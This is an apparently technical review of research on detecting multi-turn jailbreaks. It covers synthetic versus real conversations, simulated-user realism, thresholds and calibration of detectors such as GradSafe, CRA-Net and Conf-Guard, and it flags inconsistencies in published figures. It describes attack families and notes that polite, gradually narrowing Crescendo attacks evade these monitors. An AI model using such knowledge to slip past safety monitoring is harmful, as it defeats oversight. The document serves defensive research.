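The best measurements of how wording differs come from research on simulated users, in which a language model plays a customer, programmer or writer. The results apply most directly to the benign conversations in a synthetic dataset, because these simulated users are not attackers.

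*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models as substitutes for WildChat users. The researchers extracted the user's goal from each of 10,000 real conversations, 5,000 about coding and 5,000 about writing. Every simulator then pursued those goals in conversation with the same assistant. Another model described how each user behaved, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.

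If P is the share of real users in each cluster and Q the share of simulated users, the gap between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another, and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. Two groups of real users with similar goals had a JS divergence of 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246. The closest on writing was UserLM-8b, which was trained on WildChat itself and scored 0.411. A linear classifier distinguished real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator.

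On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at rejecting proposed solutions and asking for alternatives. It missed the terse, businesslike orders that real users give, and it added greetings, thanks and compliments that they rarely write. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text instead of the descriptions, the gaps were small, which they attributed to overlap in words and subject matter. The differences might therefore barely affect a detector that responds mainly to topic, but they could badly affect one that responds to tone or manner.

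Customer-service studies give similar results. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' turns contained politeness markers such as "please", compared with 19.9% of human turns. Simulated users also asked questions nearly twice as often (18.8% of turns against 9.8%). The number of turns and words per turn were similar, so generated text isn't always longer. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also reports more hedging and face-saving language from simulated customers, while real customers wrote mostly about deliveries and problems with their purchases.

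Real users also make mistakes. *TRACER* (2026) lists why judges recognised simulated customers as artificial. For Gemini and Doubao models, the judges cited a lack of typos, fillers and unfinished sentences in 93.8% to 98.8% of cases, and overly neat sentences in 41.2% to 50.6%. The simulated customers also tended to give all their information at once instead of revealing it bit by bit, as real customers did.

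One study includes the model that wrote Kulkarni's conversations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators act as airline or retail customers in 165 tasks. For each feature of behaviour, they compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

A score of 100 means the simulator and people show a behavior at the same rate. If a simulator is polite in 40% of turns and people in 20%, the score is 67. Qwen3-235B scored 60.8 for communication style, the best of the 16 simulators in the main comparison. Different groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with one another. Qwen3-235B's score for reactions to the assistant's errors was 56.3, the second worst, compared with 93.5 for people. Simulators tended to change course quietly after an error, whereas people complained.

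This could matter for jailbreaks, because a generated attacker that calmly tries another approach after a refusal would differ from a user who swears at the chatbot or repeats the same demand. The comparison with Kulkarni's data is indirect, though, because Zhou and colleagues had each simulator respond to a separate assistant, whereas Kulkarni had Qwen3-235B write both sides of the conversation.

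In research datasets, how long an attacker persists also depends on limits that researchers set. The attacks in MHJ have up to 34 turns, and each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for an attempt on HarmBench. SafeDialBench stops at 10 turns, and MultiBreak's generators had a target of two to six. These limits don't apply to real users, who may give up after one refusal or continue for hours.

There is less evidence about abrupt topic changes. SafeDialBench's reviewers sent back dialogues that were ambiguous or illogical, and they rejected a whole day's work if fewer than 95% of the sampled items passed. Even though people wrote the attacks, such quality control would remove many of the abrupt topic changes that occur in real conversations.

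### Why a generated attacker might sound cooperative

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a version of Llama-3.1-70B on single-message attacks and used it as the attacker in trial runs of 30 turns. After about 15 turns, it began to drift from the attack and copy the other model's helpful tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the other model for its insights.

Owiredu-Ashley attributes the generated attackers' politeness to the other model's replies, which are courteous even when they refuse and make up more and more of the text from which the attacker continues. If this is right, generated attackers should become more polite as a conversation goes on, and long generated attacks should be the least realistic. But Owiredu-Ashley noticed the drift during development and did not report how often it happened or test the explanation. The main experiment had only 15 conversations, a limit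 of 10 turns and an instruction not to copy the other model's tone.

Copying replies also cannot explain politeness in the opening message, because there are no replies yet. That politeness more likely comes from the model's training as an assistant. In a preliminary test on writing tasks, Mehri and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3.5-4B behaved more like real users than the version with further training.

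Safety training affects which attacks a model will write. In Owiredu-Ashley's early experiments, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to generate attacks. MultiBreak also found that models without special training often refused or wrote something that did not match the harmful goal. A developer who keeps whatever an ordinary model agrees to write may therefore get unusually mild or indirect attacks.

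### Differences that do not come from the attacker

The assistant's replies also differ between datasets. Qwen3-235B wrote the replies in Kulkarni's generated set, while GPT-4, Doubao and ChatGLM wrote those in SafeDialBench. In Kulkarni's LMSYS sample, 25 models wrote the replies, and Vicuna-13B wrote 47% of them. Kulkarni's probe processes the whole conversation up to the current turn, so it could react to the assistant's style as well as to the user. Replies also influence what users write next. For example, users may correct a weak model that misunderstands a question.

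The LMSYS sample is also entirely in English, so results on it give no information about users who write in other languages or switch between them.

The conversations also differ in subject matter. Many of the generated ones concern technical systems such as power grids, drones and cloud monitoring. SafeDialBench covers insults, stereotypes, self-harm and privacy, and the LMSYS attacks are the conversations that the moderation tool flags. Kulkarni's generated set includes benign conversations on the same subjects as its attacks. The SafeDialBench sample has no benign conversations, so its subjects and style appeared only in attacks in the probe's training data.

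## Experiments that test detectors on real conversations after synthetic training or calibration

A developer with only synthetic data can use it to train a detector, choose its threshold, or both. A transfer experiment then tests the detector on conversations from another source. Most of these experiments change the attacks and the benign conversations together, so either change could explain a bad result. Sheta and colleagues changed them one at a time when they tested the gradient probe GradSafe.

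### Same attacks, new benign conversations

GradSafe scores a single prompt, so Sheta and colleagues had to adapt it to conversations. They dropped the assistant's replies, kept the user's messages h₁ to hₘ, and moved a window of W messages along them. The window that ends at message t contains

x(t, W) = h(max(1, t − W + 1)), …, h(t)

GradSafe gives each window a score S, and the highest one becomes the score of the whole conversation H:

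S(H) = max S(x(t, W)), for t from 1 to m

With five messages and W = 3, the windows are message 1, messages 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. If they score 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.03, the conversation gets the highest score, 0.06. A single suspicious window can therefore trigger an alarm. Sheta and colleagues also tried an accumulated version, which joins all the user's messages into one text and scores it once.

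The earlier figures for WildChat, an AUROC of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 90.9%, are for the three-message window. The accumulated version did no better, as its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.74 and its false positive rate rose from 15.3% to 90.7%.

Sheta and colleagues warn that the generated chats were shorter as well as tidier. Under the maximum rule, each extra message gives a benign conversation another chance to cross the threshold. But 740 of the 2,000 WildChat conversations have only two or three user messages, about as many as the generated chats. A false positive rate of 90.9% leaves about 183 conversations unflagged. Even if all 183 were short, the detector flagged 557 of the 740 short ones, or 75%. The number of turns therefore can't account for most of the false alarms, although real messages may also be longer than generated ones.

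A benchmark whose benign conversations are all synthetic can't reveal this problem. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the documentation for a guardrail in which a language model checks up to ten turns by default, describes one such benchmark. It has 18,673 attacks, only 537 of them from MHJ, and 12,433 benign conversations. OpenAI made the benign conversations by having GPT-4.1 expand harmless single prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset into five-turn dialogues. On a sample of 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks, GPT-4.1 caught every attack at a false positive rate of 1%.

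GPT-4.1 was judging benign conversations that it had largely written itself. Its results on them may be a poor guide to its performance on real ones, since the GPT-4.1 judge that Zhang and colleagues tested raised false alarms only on WildChat conversations.

Even on the synthetic conversations, the guardrail's default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, although its AUROC was 0.93. This is probably because it gave many conversations its highest confidence score. At a detection rate of 90%, its precision was 96.8%, which implies that it flagged about 3% of the benign conversations. If all of those got the top score, any threshold that catches an attack would also flag them, exceeding the 1% limit.

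### How much of the conversation to score

GradSafe did worse with more context when tested against real benign conversations, even though multi-turn attacks spread their purpose over several messages. The table shows AUROCs against the same 2,000 WildChat conversations for, in order, MHJ attacks, machine-run Crescendo attacks, and MHJ attacks with a different model supplying the gradients.

| User messages per window | MHJ, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | MHJ, Qwen2.5-7B |
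|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All, joined together | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On MHJ attacks with Llama, the version that scored each message alone did best. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught 51% of the attacks, compared with 40% for a three-message window and 32% for the accumulated version. Short windows also did best on conversations with seven or more user messages, where windows of one or two messages had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the accumulated version.

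Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution: harmless text adds components to the gradient that do not point in the stored "unsafe" direction. If u is the part of the gradient in the unsafe direction and v is the rest, the score is

cos θ = u / √(u² + v²)

With u = 1 and v = 1, the score is 0.71. If harmless messages increase v to 3 and leave u unchanged, the score drops to 0.32.

The result held for every tactic with enough examples to test. For attacks that hide their intention in a series of harmless-looking messages, the AUROC was 0.80 with single messages and 0.70 with seven. This is surprising because the tactic is meant to make each message look innocent. Sheta and colleagues suggest that GradSafe responds to the messages closest to the harmful goal, and that the other messages only make detection harder. Direct requests, which seem the most obvious to a human reader, were the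 hardest to detect (0.76).

The accumulated version did best on Qwen2.5, which dilution doesn't explain. Sheta and colleagues built a new unsafe direction for Qwen by the same procedure, but every AUROC was below 0.60. The threshold from Llama also failed on Qwen, with false positive rates between 39% and 83%. A developer who changes the underlying model may therefore need to choose both the window and the threshold again.

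They also tested three possible repairs on Llama:

- Subtracting the score of the surrounding context reduced the AUROC from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72, depending on the method.
- Removing directions typical of benign conversations reduced it from 0.78 to 0.70 in a trial with 120 attacks and 120 benign conversations.
- Building the unsafe direction from multi-turn attacks instead of single prompts reduced it from 0.78 to 0.75, though this trial had only 20 of each.

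The first two results suggest that the gradients of real benign conversations overlap with those of attacks, so removing one also removes part of the other.

### Same benign conversations, new attacks

Machine-made attacks were much harder for GradSafe to detect than human ones. Sheta and colleagues ran Crescendo automatically on 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the attacker and Llama 3.1 8B as the target. They confirmed 149 successes. The other 51 runs crashed because the attacker's prompt became too long.

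With single messages, the AUROC for the successful attacks was 0.50, no better than guessing. With three messages it was 0.31, so the detector usually scored an ordinary WildChat conversation higher than a successful attack. The 95% confidence interval was 0.26 to 0.35, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Part of the drop may come from length. The successful Crescendo attacks have about three user messages, whereas the benign conversations match the length of MHJ attacks, which average more than five. Suppose the scores were random and independent, and the detector took the highest of k scores for an attack and the highest of m for a benign conversation. The highest of all k + m scores would be equally likely to come from any message, so the attack would win with probability

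k / (k + m)

For three attack messages and five benign ones, this is 0.375, so a detector that had learned nothing could have an AUROC well below 0.5 in this test. The AUROC of 0.50 with single messages may therefore be slightly better than chance. But the accumulated version doesn't take a maximum and still scored 0.32, so the maximum rule can't be the whole explanation.

The selection of attacks also favoured evasion. All 149 had just succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose gradients GradSafe uses. The model is more likely to refuse requests it classifies as unsafe, so those requests are less likely to be in the sample. The MHJ attacks had succeeded against other defences.

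Sheta and colleagues read the successful conversations and found polite, formal questions about history, fiction or policy that gradually narrowed in scope. The harmful material usually appeared in the model's replies, which their detector does not process. Real WildChat users can be emotional or raise sensitive subjects, so their messages can produce stronger safety gradients than a polished Crescendo prompt.

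Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta, also failed on the same attacks when given only the user's messages, with AUROCs of 0.14 to 0.19. It normally reads replies too, so this tests the effect of the restriction more than the classifier itself. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) notes that TurnGate avoids this restriction by also reading the proposed reply. However, TurnGate's results on MTID do not measure transfer, because Shen and colleagues trained it on the same dataset.

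### A threshold that missed most attacks

GradSafe and Kulkarni's synthetic-only probe flagged almost every real benign conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports the opposite error. Its detector ranked outside conversations well, but the threshold set on synthetic data was so strict that the detector missed about four attacks in five.

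The detector was trained on CRA-Bench, a set of conversations that a program assembles from templates. The first version pairs 600 attacks with 600 benign conversations on the same topics. Every conversation has eight user turns, so a detector can't separate the two groups by counting turns. The attacks fall into three families: splitting a forbidden request into fragments, wearing down the model's refusals, and collecting scattered facts about a person. A second version adds paraphrases by GPT-4o mini, and an extension to 2,000 conversations adds two more families: setting up an unrestricted persona first, and surrounding a harmful request with long, harmless distractions.

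The detector, CRA-Net, is a small neural network that updates its estimate of risk after each turn. Two of its eight inputs measure how the conversation is changing:

drift(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

compliance gradient(t) = −(slope of the refusal rate over recent turns)

Here e₀ is a numerical representation of the user's opening purpose, and eₜ represents the conversation at turn t. Drift rises when the topic moves away from the opening, and the compliance gradient rises when the model refuses less often. Other inputs include an estimate of how much sensitive information the model has revealed, the length of the reply, and the turn number.

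Mishra and colleagues tested CRA-Net outside CRA-Bench on 750 attacks from the CoSafe dataset and 222 benign conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared online. All have three user turns. CRA-Net reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks in CRA-Bench, it caught only 20.7% of the outside attacks and flagged 1.8% of the benign conversations.

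Most of GradSafe's failure comes from its threshold. A threshold set on the outside conversations themselves would catch 90% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 16%. GradSafe's ranking also got worse.

The scores may be low because the test conversations end too soon. By default, training weights errors at turn t of an n-turn conversation by t/n, so the first three turns of an eight-turn conversation have 6/36 of the total weight, or 17%. CRA-Net therefore learned mainly from later turns, which none of the outside conversations has. Other results from Mishra and colleagues fit this explanation. On 1,000 ShareGPT conversations with two to 16 user turns, CRA-Net wrongly flagged 20% at one synthetic threshold and 80% at another. They did not test the explanation directly, and some of the variation could come from differences in training data.

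### What the outside test can and cannot establish

Mishra and colleagues call the CoSafe attacks human-authored and describe the test as a transfer from synthetic to real conversations, but they don't say who wrote the attacks or how. The conversations come from a public file of 1,800 "rollouts", a word that usually refers to text generated by running a model. All 750 attacks have exactly three user turns, which suggests that the length was fixed in advance, since people who attack a model until they succeed will need different numbers of turns. The attacks are not user logs even if people wrote them, and if a language model wrote the user's messages, the test moved CRA-Net from one synthetic source of attacks to another.

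The attacks and the benign conversations also come from different datasets, so a detector can rank them correctly by recognising the source. A simple weighted sum of CRA-Net's three main signals had an AUROC of only 0.06 on the same test. Reversing its scores would have given 0.94, which is higher than CRA-Net's 0.92. The real benign conversations change topic more than the CoSafe attacks do, so a rule that treats topic changes as a sign of safety would score very well on this test without detecting any attack behaviour. CRA-Net may have learned something better than that rule, but its AUROC isn't enough to show it.

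Mishra and colleagues ran two ready-made classifiers on the same conversations. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 on the synthetic CRA-Bench but 0.695 on the outside test, even though it had not been trained on CRA-Bench.

The published table gives the other classifier, Qwen3Guard, an AUROC of 0.997 and a false positive rate of 100% at a detection rate of 90%. These numbers can't both be right. If the threshold flags every benign conversation but misses 10% of the attacks, those attacks score below every benign conversation, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.90. Tied scores can raise that limit to 0.95, but not to 0.997. One of the figures may be an error, or the false positive rate may belong to a different threshold. The table is therefore poor evidence of how many false alarms Qwen3Guard would raise.

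Mishra and colleagues also searched for attacks in 200,000 real English conversations from WildChat and found only 59 that escalated according to their moderation-based definition. The resulting scores were unreliable, and the researchers don't count the exercise as a transfer result. At that rate, about three in 10,000 conversations, building a test from real multi-turn attacks may require searching a lot of traffic.

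### Choosing the threshold on real benign conversations

Mishra and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by its false positive rate on real benign conversations, which are easier to collect than attacks, instead of by its detection rate on synthetic attacks. They tried this on the five-family version of CRA-Bench with 1,000 ShareGPT conversations. CRA-Net DA is a variant whose training discourages it from learning a conversation's attack family.

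| Detector | Basis for the threshold | Threshold | ShareGPT conversations flagged | CRA-Bench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | Synthetic attacks | 0.509 | 80% | 90% |
| CRA-Net | Real benign conversations | 0.774 | At most 1% | 64% |
| CRA-Net DA | Synthetic attacks | 0.476 | 100% | 90% |
| CRA-Net DA | Real benign conversations | 0.492 | 0% | 100% |

For CRA-Net, the new threshold removes nearly all the false alarms but misses another quarter of the attacks. This is the usual trade-off.

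The results for CRA-Net DA look too good. The detection rate rises from 90% to 100% when the threshold is raised, but a higher threshold can't catch more of the same attacks. The 90% may be the target Mishra and colleagues set on validation data, not a measurement on the test set. Raising the threshold by only 0.016 also cuts the false positive rate from 100% to 0%, so a slight change in the conversations could bring all the false alarms back. For an earlier version of the benchmark, the paper gives CRA-Net DA's false positive rate on ShareGPT as 0% in the text and 60% in a table.

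Even if this method were reliable, an operator could use it to estimate only how many ordinary users the detector disturbs, not how many real attackers it catches, because the attacks in the last column are synthetic.

The non-attacks used to set a detector's threshold also matter. In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on CoSafe, where most conversations not counted as multi-turn attacks are single, direct harmful requests. At that threshold, a simpler detector flagged all 120 ShareGPT conversations in the sample.

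### Why a guarantee depends on the calibration attacks

Conf-Guard, Zhang and colleagues' method, stops a conversation when its safety score falls to a threshold λ or below, so a higher λ is stricter. Its guarantee of stopping a chosen share of attacks in time depends on an argument about order.

For each of n known attacks, let Cᵢ be the lowest λ that would stop attack i before the user sees a harmful reply. Conf-Guard sorts these values and takes the one at position

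k = ⌈(n + 1)γ⌉

where γ is the target detection rate. If a new attack comes from the same pool as the known ones, its own value of C is equally likely to fall at any of the n + 1 positions in the combined list. The probability that it falls at or below position k is then at least k/(n + 1), which is at least γ.

Suppose a developer calibrates a detector to stop 90% of synthetic attacks. If real users' attacks are subtler, and only 60% of them have a value of C at or below the threshold, the detector will stop that 60%. Generating another 10,000 synthetic attacks wouldn't help, because they would only make the measurement of synthetic attacks more precise.

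Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer could satisfy the condition by hiring randomly chosen red teams to attack the model. The guarantee would then cover attacks by that pool of red teams, but still not by the public.

The calibration set doesn't have to be large. In the experiments, the guarantee held with as few as 15 attacks, and results with 60 were close to those with 416. A small set makes the threshold less predictable, but 60 attacks like those the detector will face in use could be more useful than thousands from a different source.

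Zhang and colleagues calibrated on ten attack strategies and tested on three others, including Crescendo. Detection stayed above the target in most cases but fell below it in some, such as when Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier, produced the scores. The same language model wrote all the attacks, so this change was milder than moving from generated attacks to real users. Mishra and colleagues saw worse results when they left one attack family at a time out of CRA-Net's training. The average AUROC on the missing family was 0.63, and for fragmented requests it was 0.34.

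When Zhang and colleagues calibrated separately on each dataset, the guarantee held even for MHJ attacks, but it was much less useful there. The table shows the share of attacks that got through when the detector wrongly halted 5% of benign conversations. WildGuard is an existing classifier, and the version of Conf-Guard shown builds on it. In all three tests, the researchers had told the target model to comply at the end of an attack.

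| Attacks and benign conversations | Missed by WildGuard alone | Missed by Conf-Guard | Target γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both generated by GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 3.4% | 97% |
| Both generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | 12.5% | 85.5% |
| MHJ attacks, WildChat benign conversations | 62.9% | 47.2% | 44.5% |

These tests did not require a threshold set on one dataset to work on another, so the last row reflects how hard it is to separate MHJ attacks from real benign conversations. An operator who accepts 5% false alarms can aim to catch 97% of attacks on GPT-4.1's conversations but only 44.5% on this more realistic mixture. The last row has only 89 attacks, so its miss rate for Conf-Guard has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

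Poor labels probably don't explain why detectors did well on the synthetic conversations. Three people checked a tenth of the attack conversations, including some based on MHJ, and agreed with the automatic labels 95.5% of the time. The conversations themselves are a more likely explanation, because Zhang and colleagues told the generator of benign conversations to ask clear, concise, information-seeking questions, which WildChat users often don't do.

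### Where synthetic training worked better

The strongest evidence for synthetic training comes from a related task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Most such conversations aren't jailbreaks, and the user usually has no reason to hide what they want.

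McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the training examples. When they first asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the examples relied too much on particular words. They then had GPT-4o invent a range of situations and write messages for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". These changes removed easy cues that real messages might lack, which may be one reason the probes transferred well.

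The best probe reads the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B and learns how much weight to give each token. Its average AUROC was above 0.95 on outside datasets that the team used for development. Probes that used every token did better than one that used only the last token. GradSafe, by contrast, got worse as it took in more text. The difference may be that a probe that learns its weights can ignore irrelevant passages.

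The evaluation was easier than real monitoring in some ways. The six outside datasets include medical dialogues and red-team prompts, but no general chatbot log like WildChat, and one is synthetic. GPT-4o wrote the training data and also labelled the test messages. McKenzie and colleagues removed borderline cases by discarding any message that GPT-4o rated 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes. They checked some of the labels by hand and found them consistent.

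Even with these advantages, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues consider both too weak to use alone where false alarms would affect users directly. They suggest using the probe as a low-compute first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model. Here too, the probe's ranking of conversations transferred better than its natural threshold. Because its scores were poorly calibrated, they treat scores near the median as uncertain, instead of scores near 0.5.

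McKenzie and colleagues continued training the probe, first trained on synthetic data, on labelled examples from the datasets used for testing, half of them high-stakes. Training on 32 examples clearly improved the probe, and with more it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B used as a monitor. Probes trained on both synthetic data and these examples also outperformed probes trained on these examples alone. This advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, but remained at 256.

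## Experiments that mix data sources and leave one out

A developer who has some real conversations can add them to the synthetic ones and train on both. Kulkarni did this with three sources, then removed each one from training in turn to test whether the detector still worked without it. The combined detection rate is 89.4%, with a false positive rate of 2.4%, but most of the attacks in the test are synthetic or come from SafeDialBench. The detector still misses more than four in ten of the attacks in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

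### How Kulkarni's probe turns a conversation into an alarm

The probe runs after every user message. It feeds the whole conversation so far into the model and records the model's internal state at one layer, at the last token. For the Qwen model in the study, this state is a vector of 5,120 numbers, v(t). Five more numbers describe how the vector has moved since the conversation began:

- drift: d(t) = ‖v(t) − v(t − 1)‖
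- cosine similarity: cos(v(t), v(t − 1))
- cumulative drift: C(t) = d(2) + … + d(t)
- acceleration: a(t) = d(t) − d(t − 1)
- mean drift: C(t) / (t − 1)

At the first message there is no earlier vector to compare, so the probe sets the cosine similarity to 1 and the other four to 0. Suppose the vector then moves by 5 units, by 6, and by 20 when the user turns to something harmful:

| User message | Drift | Cumulative drift | Acceleration | Mean drift |
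|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 31 | 14 | 10.3 |

XGBoost takes the vector and the five features as input. It builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Kulkarni used 300 trees with up to six levels each. The trees' combined output is the probability that the current turn is adversarial, and the probe flags the conversation if any turn scores above 0.5.

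Cumulative drift can only go up, so a harmless conversation that moves by a steady 5 units per message reaches 35 at the eighth message, more than the attack in the table. Many of the generated conversations have only five to seven user messages, while every LMSYS conversation in the study has at least seven. A cut-off learned from generated conversations could therefore flag real ones partly because they are long. Kulkarni tried a rule based on cumulative drift alone. The rule caught 99% to 100% of attacks in the mixed test set but also flagged 29% to 62% of the benign conversations.

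### Training on one source and then on three

The five drift features raised the probe's detection rate from 76.2% to 93.8% on generated conversations held out of training. The same kind of probe, still trained only on generated data, flagged 99.1% of the benign LMSYS conversations.

Kulkarni next trained on 2,625 conversations: 1,125 generated ones, 1,200 from LMSYS and 300 from SafeDialBench. The test set had another 1,797 from the same three sources. A probe on Qwen 2.5 32B did best, detecting 89.4% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.4%. Probes on Gemma, Mistral and Llama models detected 85.3% to 87.7% of attacks, with false positive rates between 2.8% and 4.0%.

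Existing products did much worse on this test. Lakera Guard, a commercial classifier, caught 95.2% of attacks but flagged 76.3% of benign conversations. The comparison favours the probes, though, because they were trained on conversations from all three test sources, while Lakera Guard had not been adapted to any of them.

The scores for each source vary much more than the combined scores. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate.

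| Model | Generated | LMSYS | SafeDialBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.2% / 0.5% | 58.3% / 6.9% | 99.5% / none possible |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 93.9% / 1.0% | 56.1% / 4.9% | 100% / none possible |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% / 2.0% | 55.3% / 5.4% | 100% / none possible |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.3% / 1.5% | 52.3% / 4.9% | 99.5% / none possible |

The paper's abstract gives a wider range for LMSYS, 47% to 71%, which may include other versions of the probe. Even at 71%, the probe would miss more than a quarter of the attacks.

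SafeDialBench has no benign conversations, so a detector that flags every conversation would score 100% on it. The near-perfect scores therefore can't show whether the probe recognises attacks or just the kind of conversation that SafeDialBench contains.

For an operator with real users, the LMSYS column matters most. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations are attacks. With the combined scores for Qwen, the operator would expect 447 correct alarms and 228 false ones, so two thirds of the alarms would be correct. With the LMSYS scores, the operator would expect about 277 correct alarms and 513 false ones, so roughly a third would be correct.

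In LMSYS conversations with more than 20 turns, the probes caught 31% to 42% of attacks, compared with 53% to 66% in shorter ones. This is odd, because a long conversation gives the probe more chances to score a turn above 0.5. The false positive rate was also lower in long conversations, at 0% to 2.9%. Kulkarni suggests that long benign conversations accumulate so much drift that an attack no longer stands out. Or the trees may have learned to treat great length as a sign that a conversation is benign, since very long conversations in the training mix probably come almost entirely from LMSYS, where about four in five conversations are benign.

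All four probes missed the same 32 LMSYS examples labeled as attacks. The training data may lack attacks of this kind, as Kulkarni believes, but some of the examples may not be attacks, because the label comes from a moderation tool that flags offensive content.

### The combined score does not match its parts

The combined score should be a weighted average of the scores for each source. The test set contains:

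| Source | Attacks | Benign conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 597 | 200 |
| LMSYS | 166 | 634 |
| SafeDialBench | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 963 | 834 |

For Qwen, the detection rates imply about 570 attacks caught in the generated set, 92 in LMSYS and 200 in SafeDialBench. The total is 862 of 963, or 89.5%, close to the published 89.4%. The false positive rates imply 4 false alarms in the generated set and 34 in LMSYS, which is 38 of 834, or 4.6%, but the published rate is 2.4%, or 20 false alarms. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the LMSYS false alarms alone exceed the published total.

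The other three models have the same problem:

| Model | Detection, published | Detection, rebuilt | False positives, published | False positives, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 85.3% | 86.0% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| Mistral | 87.7% | 88.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen | 89.4% | 89.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Llama | 87.3% | 88.1% | 2.9% | 4.1% |

The two sets of scores may come from different runs or slightly different test sets. One sign of this is that the LMSYS detection rates are impossible for a set of 166 attacks. Qwen's rate is 55.3%, but catching 91 of 166 attacks would give 54.8% and catching 92 would give 55.4%. All four published rates fit a set of 132 attacks. Until someone explains the mismatch, 4.6% is the safer estimate of Qwen's false positive rate on this mixture, and 5.4% on its real conversations.

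### What a detector could score by recognising the source

Attacks make up 75% of the generated conversations in the test set, 21% of the LMSYS ones and all of the SafeDialBench ones, so a detector can use a conversation's source to help predict whether it is an attack. A rule based only on source, which flags every generated or SafeDialBench conversation and passes every LMSYS one, would catch 597 + 200 = 797 of the 963 attacks (83%) and flag 200 of the 834 benign conversations (24%).

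That detection rate is only two points below Gemma's, although the rule detects no attack behaviour. The rule's false positive rate is far higher than that of Kulkarni's probe, so the probe must detect more than the source. The probe also separates attacks from benign conversations within the generated set, where knowing the source doesn't help.

A more capable detector could have a worse failure that its overall score hides. Suppose it classifies every generated conversation correctly, flags everything from SafeDialBench and flags nothing from LMSYS. It would catch 83% of all attacks with no false alarms but miss every attack by a real user.

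Kulkarni's probe catches about half of the LMSYS attacks while flagging only about one in twenty benign LMSYS conversations, so it has also learned something useful about that source. But the combined score isn't a good measure of how much it has learned. If the test set had contained 2,000 SafeDialBench conversations instead of 200, Qwen's combined detection rate would have risen to about 96% without any change to the probe.

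A detector can use a source shortcut without seeing the dataset's name, because the assistant's style, the subject, the length of the conversation or the user's politeness could all reveal the source. One result suggests that this shortcut is harder to exploit than it seems. Kulkarni trained a text classifier on word frequencies, which ought to differ between the sources, yet it flagged 58.6% of the benign conversations in the mixed test. However, the classifier scores each turn, so errors on single turns could add up in the longer LMSYS conversations even if it usually recognised the source.

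### Removing one source from training

Kulkarni's leave-one-source-out experiment trains models on two sources and tests them on the third. The ranges cover the four models, and the training counts are calculated from the size of each source.

| Source left out | Attacks in training | Benign in training | Detection on the missing source | False positives on the missing source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
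| LMSYS | 1,185 | 240 | 100% | 100% |
| SafeDialBench | 1,134 | 1,191 | 0% | None possible |
| Generated | 549 | 951 | 18–55% | 12–48% |

When LMSYS is left out of training, the probe flags every real conversation. Its 100% detection rate is worthless because its false positive rate is also 100%. The 240 benign conversations that remain in the training set are all generated, and most are about technical or security subjects, so the probe was never trained on an ordinary chat.

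Without SafeDialBench in its training data, the probe misses all 200 SafeDialBench attacks on all four models. With 300 SafeDialBench conversations in the training data, it catches nearly all of these attacks. Kulkarni takes this as evidence that the three sources contain different kinds of attack and that a detector needs all of them. The strategies differ but overlap somewhat. For example, SafeDialBench includes role play, and the generated attacks include a category in which the user adds one role after another. If the probe had learned about these tactics in general, it should have caught at least a few of the SafeDialBench attacks without training on that source.

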